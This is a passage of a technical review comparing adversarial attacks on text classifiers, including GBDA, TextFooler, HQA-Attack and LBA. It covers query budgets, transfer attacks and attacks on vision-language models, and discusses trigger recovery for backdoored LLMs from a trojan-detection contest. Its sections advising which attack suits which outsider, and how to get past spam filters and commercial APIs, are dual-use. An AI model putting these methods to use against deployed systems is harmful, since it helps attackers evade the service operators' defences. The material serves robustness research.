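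The meaning of the second depends on how a reader repairs the broken phrase. With "isn't also", the hypothesis still denies that the board is fairly representative, but with "is also" it affirms this. In that case, the victim model's answer that the premise neither implies nor contradicts the hypothesis is reasonable, because the premise mentions only that steps are under way to make the board more representative.

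GPT-2 makes a real error on the restaurant review. The reviewer gives the place five stars for history and tells anyone who wants a tasty meal to go elsewhere, so a food rating of 1 is as negative as a rating of 0. The edit changes a fact but not the sentiment, yet GPT-2's prediction moves from 99.9% negative to 96.5% positive. The same edit would be invalid if the task were to extract the rating. The item about Turkey is probably another error by the victim model, since accession talks are still world news.

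These judgements cover only a few texts, and most papers print hand-picked examples. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues printed ten random attempts by TextFooler, nine of which succeeded. One changes "a story powerful enough" to "a story pompous enough". Another edits a sentence about missteps that send a riveting story "down the path of the mundane". Many readers would call the original sentence negative, but BERT rated it 99% positive and switched to negative only after TextFooler's edits.

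### Hard limits and soft penalties

GBDA could make the "varying" swap because its similarity constraint is soft. Going by the printed confidences, the swap moved the victim's logits by at least

ln(0.98/0.02) + ln(0.86/0.14) = 5.7

in the attacker's favour. Suppose that "no" carries 4% of the weight in BERTScore and that its best match falls from 1 to 0.5. Ignoring any effect on later words, the score drops by 0.02. The penalty is then 1.0 with a similarity weight of 50 and 4.0 with a weight of 200. The swap is worth making in both cases. The penalty is lightest on common words, including some that can reverse a statement, such as "no" and "not".

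Leiter and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, note that BERTScore also tends to use only a narrow part of its scale. They mention a nonsensical output that scored 0.74. A small drop in score can therefore reflect a large loss of meaning.

A hard constraint works differently because it applies even when breaking it would help the attack succeed. TextGrad may replace only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so it could not replace "no", however much the swap would lower its loss. But the same rule would also forbid changing "0" to "1" in the restaurant review, which was a valid attack.

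Soft penalties remain in use. Waghela, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation*, choose words by gradient, replace them with synonyms and combine two terms:

L = L_model + λ · ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖².

L_model is the victim's loss, which the attacker wants to raise, and the second term is the squared distance between the two texts' embeddings, which the attacker wants to lower. The paper adds the two terms, but maximising their sum, L, would reward distance, so the working version presumably subtracts the second term. The paper reports an average similarity of 0.94 on AG News, compared with 0.63 for BERT-Attack. But BERT-Attack's similarity scores and query counts match those in Guo and colleagues' table, which suggests that Waghela and colleagues copied them. If they scored their own texts with a different encoder, the gap is weak evidence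 that their attack preserves meaning better.

### Why a search finds the score's mistakes

Hard limits also fail when the score behind them is wrong, and a search for adversarial texts tends to find those failures. Suppose an attack considers 1,000 altered texts, and the alterations change the correct label of 900 of them. A similarity check rejects 95% of these invalid texts and none of the 100 valid ones, so 45 invalid and 100 valid texts pass. A good classifier will give the new, correct label to most of the invalid texts, say 40, and will misclassify perhaps 5 of the valid ones. The attack counts all 45 changed predictions as successes, although 40 of them come from invalid texts and the check was right about 95% of the time.

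The share of invalid successes grows as the attacked model improves, because a better model makes fewer real mistakes but still changes its prediction when the meaning changes. An attack that follows the gradient of a similarity model adds to the problem, because it moves towards texts that the similarity model wrongly scores as close to the original. A high score from that model is therefore weak evidence that the meaning survived.

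A good defence of GBDA's scores is that they come from different models than the ones used in the attack. GBDA optimises BERTScore, but its reported similarity is measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, and Hou and colleagues measure fluency with a different model from the one in GBDA's penalty. If anything, the choice of encoder favours the older attacks, since TextFooler and BAE use it to filter their texts, yet GBDA still scores higher than TextFooler.

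Some evidence suggests that a similarity model the attack didn't use helps identify which examples keep their meaning. Leiter and colleagues used TextFooler and BERT-Attack to fool automatic measures of translation quality, then ranked the altered translations mainly by such a model. Three of the researchers judged samples from the top and bottom tenths and found that the top group had kept its meaning better.

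But even with half the sample drawn from the top tenth, the judges found only about 9% of the 240 altered translations to be as adequate as before. Translation is a harsher test than sentiment classification, since changing "Bill is rich" to "Tom is rich" leaves the sentiment alone but ruins a translation. A second model can also make the same mistakes as the first. Language models learn from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites often appear in the same contexts, so both models may rate a reversed sentence as close to the original. Morris and colleagues report that the Universal Sentence Encoder's scores correlate at 0.78 with human ratings in a standard test of sentence similarity. That is useful for ranking ordinary sentence pairs, but an attack selects unusual ones.

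### Thresholds set by human judgement

Morris and colleagues studied what happens when an attack's limits match what people consider the same meaning. For each attack and dataset, they had ten people rate each of 100 successful adversarial texts. People rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 means "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of the 2018 genetic attack averaged 2.70.

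A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were mistakes that people rarely make. Across 3,115 pairs of texts, the checker found "a" or "an" before a plural noun, as in "a grates, lanky flick", 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions. In a separate test on short film reviews, people suspected 57% of TextFooler's texts and 19% of the originals of having been altered, close to the rates in the later survey of 378 readers.

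The researchers then looked for stricter limits. People rated pairs of words, then whole texts produced with five different sentence thresholds. On average, they agreed that meaning survived when the similarity was at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences. (The sentence scores came from a version of BERT trained to judge similarity, so the 0.98 limit can't be applied to the scores in Guo and colleagues' table.) TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler with these limits and a grammar check, succeeded far less often. The figures are success rates against BERT in per cent:

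| Task | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | TFAdjusted without the word limit | TFAdjusted without the sentence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 | 45.0 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 | 22.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 28.7 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 | 31.2 |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 | 44.4 |

The average meaning score rose to 4.06 on IMDB and 4.18 on Rotten Tomatoes, but reached only 3.94 on Yelp. Most of the restraint on the attack came from the word limit. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeded slightly more often than ordinary TextFooler, even though every text still had a sentence similarity of at least 0.98. Evidently, even a very high minimum for whole-text similarity does little to restrain an attack on long reviews.

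*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) shows why the word limit matters so much. It sorts candidate replacements into words that match the original word's sense, words that match another of its senses, other forms of the same word, antonyms and unrelated words. For "on", word vectors built for finding synonyms produce "dated", "circa" and the French and Spanish words "sur" and "sobre". BERT gives "completed", "contested" and "after" when "on" is masked, and "off" and "considered" when it is visible. Few of these would preserve a sentence's meaning.

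Morris and colleagues also ran greedy and genetic search under the same limits. On Rotten Tomatoes, with TextFooler's original limits, genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and greedy search on 91.1%. With the stricter limits, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%, a gap of about one standard error for 1,000 texts, although genetic search used more than 160 times as many queries. Tightening the limits lowered the success rate by about 80 points, while switching the search method changed it by at most 4. TextFooler beat the genetic attack in earlier work because TextFooler's limits were looser.

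This matters for GBDA because its leads over word-replacement attacks are often small and come from experiments that didn't hold the attacks to a common standard for preserving meaning. The small gain from genetic search suggests that few successful texts exist among TextFooler's synonyms under strict limits, rather than that a simpler search misses many of them. GBDA can draw on a much larger vocabulary, so it might find others.

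### What survived the AdvGLUE filter

The most quoted figure on invalid attacks comes from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021). According to the abstract, around 90% of the examples from most attack algorithms either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. Wang, Xu and colleagues used 14 kinds of attack and hand-written test to build AdvGLUE, a harder version of a standard set of language tasks, but they did not include GBDA.

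The paper's detailed figures don't support that interpretation. Before anyone read a text, the researchers discarded it if it failed to fool two other models, or if a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of its words. A text can fail either test and still be valid. On SST-2, these two filters removed 78% of the successful word-level texts. Five people then labelled each remaining text, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed and the majority chose the original label.

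The share of texts that failed at the human stage can be worked out from the paper's figures. The table gives it in per cent for four attacks. CompAttack is a white-box method that optimises changes to embeddings, and TextBugger mainly misspells words:

| Task | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | CompAttack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 63 | 52 | 50 | 22 |
| MNLI | 78 | 80 | 83 | 35 |
| RTE | 57 | 68 | 59 | 26 |
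| QNLI | 75 | 76 | 71 | 54 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 71 | 83 | 74 | 45 |

These rates are below 90% for the word-replacement attacks but still high. CompAttack's use of gradients gave it no consistent advantage. Misspellings did much better, presumably because people can recover the original word.

Some unaltered texts would fail the same test. On average, each annotator labeled 89.2% of ordinary SST-2 sentences and 80.4% of MNLI examples correctly. If their errors were independent, at least four out of five would choose the correct label for about 91% and 75% of texts, so the test would reject roughly 9% and 25% of the originals. The attacks clearly caused more failures than that, but the filters could have biased the failure rates in either direction. Removing heavily edited texts probably lowered the rates. Keeping only texts that fooled several models probably raised them,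 since a text whose meaning has changed should "fool" every good model.

Later work has repeated the 90% figure without this detail. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which describes how to build a Tibetan benchmark, cites it as a reason to screen texts automatically before people rate them. Annotators then score each altered text from 1 to 5 for visual and semantic similarity to the original, and a text enters the benchmark only if every annotator gives it a 4 or 5. Morris and colleagues had warned against asking about similarity, because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if they mean different things.

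## What distributional attacks cost and what access they need

GBDA requires more from an attacker than word replacement does. It needs the victim's gradients, a second language model with the same vocabulary and, on short texts, far more computing time. An attacker can avoid some of these requirements by preparing the texts on another model and sending only the finished texts to the target.

### A second model with the same vocabulary

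The causal (left-to-right) language model used for GBDA's penalties must use the same token numbering as the victim model, because each column of Θ stands for one token. If column 5,000 stood for "worry" in the victim and "juice" in the language model, the fluency penalty would apply to a different text from the one the victim receives.

When the victim is built on GPT-2, the original GPT-2 can do this job. BERT has no ready-made left-to-right counterpart, so Guo and colleagues trained one with BERT's vocabulary on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. According to Hou and colleagues, the public code includes a suitable language model only for BERT's vocabulary. They therefore ran GBDA on BERT but not on RoBERTa or ALBERT, so GBDA is missing from ten of their fifteen comparisons on ordinary models.

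This is more an inconvenience than a fundamental limit, because an attacker can train the missing model once and reuse it on every victim with that vocabulary. RoBERTa has almost the same tokens as GPT-2 in a different order, so rearranging GPT-2's embeddings might be enough. Word-replacement attacks avoid the problem because they send the victim ordinary text.

### Memory and running time

Θ itself takes up little memory, but each iteration creates ten noisy copies of it. For a review of 215 tokens, these take up

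10 × 215 × 30,522 × 4 bytes = 262 megabytes.

The language model's scores for every possible token take up an equal amount of memory, and gradients can double the total to about a gigabyte. That fits on the 16-gigabyte graphics cards Hou and colleagues used, but it limits how many texts an attacker can process at once.

Running time is a bigger problem. Hou and colleagues timed six attacks on the short film-review extracts of SST-2:

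| Attack | Seconds per text |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1.03 |
| BAE | 1.15 |
| BERT-Attack | 1.69 |
| TextGrad | 3.65 |
| BBA | 9.41 |
| GBDA | 11.44 |

Guo and colleagues report that GBDA takes 20 seconds per text, which they call "on par" with BERT-Attack. Both accounts may be right, because GBDA runs 100 iterations however short the text is, while a greedy attack needs fewer queries for a short text. Li, Ma and colleagues had timed BERT-Attack at 16 seconds and TextFooler at 42 on long IMDB reviews. GBDA's speed disadvantage is therefore probably largest on single sentences and may disappear on full reviews.

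Each of the 1,000 mixed texts in a GBDA run needs a forward and a backward pass through both the victim and the language model. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about 6,000 forward passes. BERT-Attack averages 213 queries on an AG News item, and each query is one forward pass. The running times differ by less than these counts do, partly because a graphics card can process ten of the mixed texts together.

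The same arithmetic roughly explains TextGrad's speed. One run passes 400 texts through the victim model, 20 at each of 20 steps, and Hou and colleagues report an average of 1.6 to 1.8 restarts. If that figure includes the first run, TextGrad processes 640 to 720 texts with one model, while GBDA processes 1,000 texts with each of two models. TextGrad therefore does about a third of GBDA's work, which is consistent with it taking about a third of the time.

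### Edits that cannot change the length

Because Θ has a fixed number of rows, GBDA can't add or remove tokens. It could turn "a good film" into "a fine film", but not into "a good little film". Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction may make the altered texts less natural.

One remedy comes from a separate group, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks*. Their method, VL-Attack, adds a special blank token to BERT's vocabulary. While training BERT on a task, they insert the blank at random places without changing the correct answer, so BERT learns to ignore it. The attack then makes one edit at a time, choosing at random between three kinds:

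- **Replacement**: swap a token for the plausible alternative that should raise the victim's loss most.
- **Insertion**: add a blank, then replace it in the same way.
- **Deletion**: remove the token whose replacement by a blank should raise the loss most.

For all three, the gradient gives an estimate of the change in the loss:

(e(new token) − e(old token)) · gradient at that position.

The two embeddings are swapped in the paper's deletion formula. As printed, it would select the least damaging deletion, so this is probably a misprint.

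VL-Attack cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.4% to 3.5% by changing 1.3% of the tokens. HotFlip, which mainly replaces words, left 8.2% accuracy after changing 2.7%. Three people judged samples of the altered reviews. They rated the grammar of VL-Attack's texts at 4.57 out of 5 and HotFlip's at 4.02, compared with 4.88 for the originals. They gave the original label to 85% of VL-Attack's texts and 73% of HotFlip's. VL-Attack's insertions and deletions seem to improve both strength and quality, though its use of BERT to suggest plausible words may explain part of the difference.

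The victim must be trained to ignore the blank, so only someone who controls its training can use the attack. GBDA could use the same idea by starting with extra blank rows in Θ and allowing any row to become blank, but its victim would need the same training. BAE and CLARE can insert words using only the victim's outputs.

### Splitting the text into tokens again

About 2% of the tokens GBDA chooses change when the victim model re-tokenizes the finished text. Guo and colleagues measured all their accuracy figures after re-tokenization, so these changes do not inflate GBDA's results.

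At a rate of 2%, a 43-token news item would have just under one changed token on average. If the errors were independent, 42% of such items would be unchanged, but only 1.3% of 215-token reviews would. In practice the errors probably cluster around the altered words, so more texts than this should be unchanged. Guo and colleagues suggest sampling again until the text splits into the tokens GBDA chose. The attacker needs only the tokenizer to check this, so resampling would use no extra queries.

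### Preparing on one model and attacking another

GBDA's transfer attack, which is prepared on GPT-2, is the best answer to the objections about access. The attacker sends the target plain text and gets back only a label, so the attack doesn't need the target's gradients or vocabulary.

The attack also needs few queries on longer texts. This table gives the average number per text against BERT:

| Task | GBDA, transfer | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | BAE |
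|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 107 | 213 | 357 | 419 |
| Yelp | 43 | 273 | 743 | 434 |
| IMDB | 116 | 454 | 1,134 | 592 |
| MNLI, hypothesis altered | 37 | 19 | 78 | 68 |
| MNLI, premise altered | 133 | 44 | 152 | 120 |

GBDA needs the fewest queries on the first three tasks, but BERT-Attack needs fewer on MNLI, where the texts are short. A greedy attack needs more queries for longer texts, while each GBDA draw can change the whole text at once.

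A typical successful transfer attack probably needs even fewer queries than these averages suggest. On AG News, BERT still classified 8.8% of texts correctly after the attack. If the attacker used all 1,000 draws on each of those texts, they account for 88 of the average 107 queries, and the other texts needed only about 21 each. An attacker who stopped after 100 draws would therefore lose at most about a fifth of the successes on AG News and save most of the queries. In all of Guo and colleagues' transfer results, the average is 9 to 59 queries above the number that the failures alone would produce.

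The attack also worked on three other models, though usually less well than on BERT. The figures are after-attack accuracy in per cent, and a dash means there is no result:

| Target | AG News | Yelp | IMDB | MNLI, hypothesis | MNLI, premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 8.8 | 2.6 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 10.8 |
| ALBERT | 7.5 | 5.9 | 13.1 | – | – |
| RoBERTa | 10.7 | – | 17.4 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| XLNet | – | – | 12.1 | 3.9 | 13.7 |

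Guo and colleagues used the same Θ against every target, so once an attacker has prepared a text, attacking another model costs only queries.

A single altered text transfers much less reliably. Hou and colleagues took SST-2 texts altered to fool BERT, RoBERTa or ALBERT and tried them on the other two models. BERT-Attack succeeded 79% to 86% of the time on the model it had attacked, but 32% to 43% of the time on the others. TextGrad's success rate was 94% to 96% on the attacked model and 50% to 65% on the others. These attacks can stop as soon as the label changes, so a slightly different model may still classify the text correctly. GBDA's safety margin κ pushes its texts further past that point, and it can draw up to 1,000 texts to find one that works. Without a test that gives every attack the same number of attempts, it is unclear how much of GBDA's advantage comes from the distribution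 itself.

### When the training data also differ

An outsider may not have the target's training data, so Guo and colleagues also prepared attacks on a model trained on one set of reviews and used them against a model trained on another. XLM is a language model trained on English and German. The figures are again after-attack accuracy in per cent:

| Model used for preparation and target | Trained on IMDB, target trained on Yelp | Trained on Yelp, target trained on IMDB |
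|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-2 | 22.1 | 3.2 |
| XLM to XLM | 7.0 | 14.4 |
| BERT to BERT | 19.3 | 15.4 |
| GPT-2 to BERT | 26.1 | 11.1 |

On Yelp, the training data seem to matter more than the type of model. Moving the attack from GPT-2 to BERT with the same training data left only 2.6% accuracy, while moving it between two GPT-2 models with different training data left 22.1%. Changing both the model type and the data left 26.1%, and the average number of queries rose from 43 to 319.

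IMDB shows no such pattern, possibly because the datasets differ in size. Yelp has hundreds of thousands of training reviews and IMDB only tens of thousands, so a model trained on Yelp may be a better stand-in. But XLM's results go the other way, so size can't be the whole explanation.

### What a query count leaves out

A query count is the number of requests an attacker sends to the target. It matters if the target charges for each request. *TextHacker* (2022), which introduces a label-only attack, points out that a service can also block anyone who sends too many requests in a short time.

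The query count excludes the attacker's preparation, which for GBDA's transfer attack includes collecting labelled data, training GPT-2 on the task and optimising Θ for every text. At 20 seconds per text, preparing 1,000 texts takes five and a half hours before the first query. TextFooler needs none of this because it uses the target model's outputs to guide its search. But GBDA's preparation happens on the attacker's own computer, where the target model's owner cannot detect it.

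*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) had already criticised transfer attacks for the resources needed to train a substitute model and for assuming that examples carry over between architectures. GBDA's results largely answer the criticism about carrying over between architectures, but the one about training a substitute still applies.

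### Word replacement using only labels

Guo and colleagues present the ability to work with labels alone as an advantage over TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE, which need probabilities. But other word-replacement attacks also work with labels alone. Maheshwary and colleagues described one several months before GBDA appeared, and it needs no training data or substitute model:

1. Replace randomly chosen words with synonyms until the label changes, up to 30% of the text.
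2. Put back as many original words as possible while the victim remains wrong.
3. Use a genetic algorithm to find a version closer in meaning to the original, rejecting any that no longer fools the victim.

This works because the attacker can compute similarity without querying the victim model, and needs the victim's label only to check whether a candidate still succeeds. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 5.8% on AG News, 5.2% on Yelp and 1.1% on IMDB. Its weakness is that it needs many queries, since improving a single word can mean testing all 50 of its synonyms.

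Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, keep the random start but replace the genetic search. Their attack restores the original words one at a time, then tests a small sample of synonyms for each word that remains changed and uses word vectors to choose a better one. It has a budget of 1,000 queries per text. This table sets its results on BERT beside those of GBDA's transfer attack:

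| Task | GBDA, accuracy left | GBDA, similarity | HQA-Attack, accuracy left | HQA-Attack, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 8.8% | 0.69 | 2.8% | 0.74 |
| Yelp | 2.6% | 0.83 | 0.6% | 0.82 |
| IMDB | 8.5% | 0.92 | 0.1% | 0.89 |

Both papers measure similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, but they used different samples of texts and probably different copies of BERT. HQA-Attack's results still make it hard to argue that an attacker who sees only the model's labels needs a distributional attack. GBDA's remaining advantage is that it uses fewer queries on average.

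HQA-Attack's low after-attack accuracy comes entirely from its random start, which usually fools the victim model by changing a large part of the text. The attack uses its remaining queries to make the text more like the original, so many of the changes remain when the query budget is small. In tests by *LBA*, HQA-Attack still changed 34% of the words in AG News items after 100 queries, compared with 15% after 300.

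Label-only attacks can also be used against commercial services. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attacked text classifiers run by Google and Alibaba, using 350 queries for each of 100 film-review extracts. The attacks changed 6% to 7% of the words, and the altered texts had average similarities of 0.82 and 0.83 to the originals.

### Sampling without gradients

LBA combines features of the two families. It replaces words with synonyms and uses only the victim's labels, but it searches by sampling from an approximate distribution of good adversarial texts. After a random start, each step proposes a new synonym for one of the changed words. LBA scores the resulting text on its similarity, its fluency, and how often changes at that position have fooled the victim. It then accepts or rejects the proposal at random, with a higher chance of acceptance for better-scoring texts, and queries the victim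 only with accepted texts.

On AG News, *LBA* reports the following success rates against BERT. TextFooler could see the victim's probabilities, while LBA could see only its labels:

| Queries allowed | LBA | TextFooler | Similarity of LBA's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78.0% | 16.1% | 0.85 |
| 200 | 86.0% | 36.2% | 0.85 |
| 300 | 87.7% | 55.9% | 0.87 |

GBDA's transfer attack succeeded on 90.7% of AG News texts with an average of 107 queries, but the similarity of its texts to the originals was only 0.69. It could use up to 1,000 queries on a difficult text, whereas LBA's budgets are firm limits. The two attacks seem fairly close in efficiency, and LBA needs no labelled data. LBA's results suggest that sampling can help even when the attacker has no access to gradients.

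### Attacks without queries

Some attackers receive no feedback. A spammer, for example, may have one chance to get a message through a filter and never learn what the filter decided. *Q-FAKER* addresses this case with an attack that submits only one text. It adds a small classifier to GPT-2 and trains the classifier on a different dataset for the same task. It then keeps the first half of the original text and has GPT-2 write a new second half, using the classifier's gradients to steer GPT-2 towards words that should cause a wrong answer.

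The success rate ranged from 0.7% on one set of spam emails to 54.6% on a set of company emails containing sensitive information. TextFooler never exceeded 0.2% in the same experiments, but it was limited to ten queries per text, too few even to rank the words in most texts.

Rewriting half a text can also remove the reason for its label. In one of the paper's examples, two people who "were part of enrons office of the chairman" become part of "the same enrons group". The new sentence reveals less, so a detector may be right to ignore it. However, when four people labelled texts from another sensitive-information dataset, their accuracy fell only from 84% on the originals to 82% on the rewrites.

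GBDA could also work without queries if the attacker drew one text from Θ and submitted it without checking the result. Its published transfer tests allowed up to 1,000 draws, so they don't show how often a single draw would succeed.

### Which attacker each family suits

White-box GBDA mainly suits developers, who have the model's parameters and can wait for the results. Its large vocabulary makes it useful alongside word-replacement attacks in a robustness test. It is less practical for generating training data. At the speeds Hou and colleagues measured, altering 10,000 short sentences one at a time would take about 32 hours with GBDA, 10 with TextGrad and 3 with TextFooler.

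An outsider who can see probabilities would probably do better to start with TextFooler or BERT-Attack, which need no training data and run quickly on short texts. If the target returns only labels, GBDA's transfer attack suits an attacker who has labelled data similar to the target's, a strict limit on queries and several models to attack with the same texts. Without such data, HQA-Attack is a better choice when the attacker can make 1,000 queries per text, and LBA is better when they can make only one or two hundred.

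## Does the comparison hold for vision-language and large language models?

Published tests don't show that the comparison holds for either kind of model. Ramesh Babu and colleagues wrote that distributional attacks find "stronger and more natural" examples, but they never tested their text attack separately from an image attack. On large language models, the distributional attack GBDA has done worse than methods that swap one token at a time, although the tasks were very different from fooling a text classifier.

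### An attack on images and questions together

A vision-language model takes an image and a text, such as a photo of a room and a question about the table in it. Ramesh Babu and colleagues attack such models without any feedback from them. They train a surrogate model that turns an image and a question into one vector, and use a second network to turn the answer into another. Training brings the first vector close to the vector for the correct answer. The attack then alters the image and the question to minimise the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

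This similarity replaces GBDA's margin loss. The attack uses its gradient to change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 3% of the possible range, and to update a matrix Θ for the question. The update to Θ also includes GBDA's usual penalties for poor fluency and changes in meaning.

The study used 1,000 examples per dataset that all the victim models had answered correctly. In visual reasoning, the model judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of images. BSA changes only the image, BERT-Attack changes only the text, and the last two attacks can change both. The figures are success rates in per cent, as Ramesh Babu and colleagues give them:

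| Task and victim | BSA | BERT-Attack | VLAttack | Ramesh Babu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ViLT | 65.2 | 17.2 | 78.1 | 94.3 |
| Questions, BLIP | 25.0 | 21.0 | 48.8 | 91.0 |
| Questions, GIT | – | – | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Reasoning, ViLT | 52.2 | 32.2 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Reasoning, BLIP | 27.2 | 33.8 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Reasoning, GIT | – | – | 41.8 | 54.5 |

The new attack has the highest success rate in every row. But the study doesn't give separate results for its text and image attacks, so readers can't tell how much the distribution over questions contributed. The study claims in its description of the method that the examples are stronger and more natural, but it reports no similarity scores, perplexity or reader ratings, so its experiments don't test whether they are more natural.

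### Figures from an earlier study

The rival attacks' figures for visual question answering match those in *VLATTACK* (2023), which introduced VLAttack, to the second decimal place. Most of the figures for visual reasoning also match, and the few exceptions look like copying errors. Ramesh Babu and colleagues therefore probably copied the results instead of rerunning the attacks.

The GIT rows seem to compare attacks on different models. *VLATTACK* didn't test GIT, and the figures in those rows are its results for another model, OFA. The *VLATTACK* figures in the reasoning row also come from a different task, which asks whether an image supports a sentence. The BLIP rows may have a similar problem, because Ramesh Babu and colleagues say they attacked InstructBLIP, a later model than the BLIP in *VLATTACK*. Only the ViLT rows clearly compare attacks on the same kind of model.

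Even on ViLT, the attacks had different limits, which favoured the distributional attack on text and the older attacks on images. In *VLATTACK*, BERT-Attack could change only one word per text and had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95. The questions average 6.21 tokens, so it had few words to choose from. The distributional attack has soft penalties and no stated limit on the number of changed words. But the older image attacks could shift each pixel by 16/255, twice as far as the distributional attack could.

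The image could explain much of the new attack's success. On visual question answering with ViLT, the image attack BSA succeeded almost four times as often as the text attack BERT-Attack. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found that altered images could control the output of several open vision-language models in every test, while optimised text usually failed. The study set no tight limit on how far the image could change, but its result is consistent with gradients being harder to use on discrete text. On visual reasoning, however, BERT-Attack fooled BLIP more often than BSA did.

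To isolate the effect of the text method, researchers could combine the same image attack with questions altered by GBDA or by BERT-Attack, under the same limit on changed words. They would also need to run the image attack and each text attack alone. People would then have to answer the altered questions, because changing "jacket" to "hat" in "What colour is the jacket?" can change the correct answer.

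### Changed answers that are still correct

A model can also change its answer without making a mistake, for example from "couch" to "sofa". In *VLATTACK*, three workers judged each of 650 answers that ViLT gave after the attack, looking at the original image and question. By majority vote, 287 answers were definitely wrong and 307 definitely correct, and the workers were unsure about the other 56.

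VLAttack's automatic success rate on this task was 78.1%. If the 650 examples were a random sample of all attacked inputs, about 507 of them would have counted as successes and 143 as failures. At least 164 of the 307 correct answers, or about a third of all successes, would then have been counted as successes. Ramesh Babu and colleagues also count any changed answer as a success and report no such check, so some of the successes in their 94.3% may not be errors either.

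### Hidden triggers in a large language model

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 contest at the AI conference NeurIPS, tested GBDA on a larger language model. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) describe the task in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. The organisers trained a model to produce 100 target strings, each in response to any of ten planted trigger texts. Entrants received all 100 targets but the triggers for only 20, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

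One score measured how closely the proposed triggers matched the planted ones, and another how closely the model's output matched the target. Both use word overlap and run from 0 to 1. These are the results on a model with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Method | Match with planted triggers | Match with target output |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
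| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

PEZ moves embeddings and rounds them to the nearest tokens. UAT, ARCA and GCG use gradients to shortlist token swaps, then test them on the model.

GBDA's triggers almost never produced the target. This is weak evidence against distributional attacks in general, because the standard version of GCG did almost as badly, while the winning team's version scored close to perfect. The settings and starting point evidently matter a great deal, and Maloyan and colleagues report no similarly tuned version of GBDA. They credit one discovery about starting points to Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won one of the contest's tracks. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* reports that a search for one target went much faster if it started from a known trigger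 for another, even when the two targets had nothing obvious in common.

Maloyan and colleagues report that simple evolutionary searches using only the model's outputs could also find triggers that worked, so neither a distribution nor gradients were necessary for success.

The scores for matching the planted triggers are weak evidence of how well any method works. Sentences drawn at random from text similar to the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, and even the winning team did no better. Many different texts can produce the same output, and nothing in the optimisation favours the one that the organisers planted.

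### Tests with a guaranteed solution

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the search is weak. To tell which, Carlini and colleagues built harmless tests on GPT-2 that they knew had a solution. For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but putting "The first name [" before "Barack" makes a closing bracket the likely continuation.

The researchers tried up to a million short contexts in front of each prompt and chose an output that appeared only about once in a million tries. An attack then had to find a context that produced this output. The table gives the share of tests each attack passed. In the last three rows, the attack could use more tokens than the known solution needed:

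| Tokens the attack could use | GBDA | ARCA | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 3.1% | 11.1% | 100% |
| 2 times as many | 6.2% | 14.6% | 100% |
| 5 times as many | 8.8% | 25.8% | 100% |
| 10 times as many | 9.5% | 30.6% | 100% |

Brute force passes every test because the researchers used it to build the tests, so the useful comparison is between ARCA and GBDA. ARCA passed at least about three times as many tests as GBDA in three of the four rows, and more than twice as many in the other. One plausible reason is that ARCA tests its best candidates as real tokens, while GBDA follows gradients computed on mixtures. If only one context in a million works, a mixture of several contexts may give little idea of which one it is. TextGrad's results on classifiers also suggested that computing gradients on real texts helps.

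Carlini and colleagues stress that these attacks mostly succeed at the tasks they were designed for and that this test is much harder. GBDA's low scores are therefore consistent with its success against BERT, where the attacker starts with a text near the boundary between two labels and only has to move it across.

Other research also finds gradients less useful for discrete text than for images. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that their token search succeeded more often when it did not use gradients to choose candidates. They treat a model's measured robustness under attack as an upper bound on its true robustness, because a better search might find failures that the attack missed. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that people still find stronger attacks for bypassing chatbots' refusals than automated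 optimisers do.

### Word replacement against GPT-4o

Large language models can also work as classifiers if a prompt lists the possible labels, and here word-replacement attacks still apply. Wang and colleagues compared their clustering-based attack with several earlier ones in 2025. These are the results on GPT-4o, which returned only labels:

| Attack | Emotional messages, success | Average queries | Film reviews, success | Average queries |
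|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE Attack | 58.0% | 16.9 | 55.6% | 12.1 |
| HQA-Attack | 32.4% | 6.8 | 36.3% | 6.9 |
| LeapAttack | 30.3% | 6.7 | 36.2% | 7.1 |
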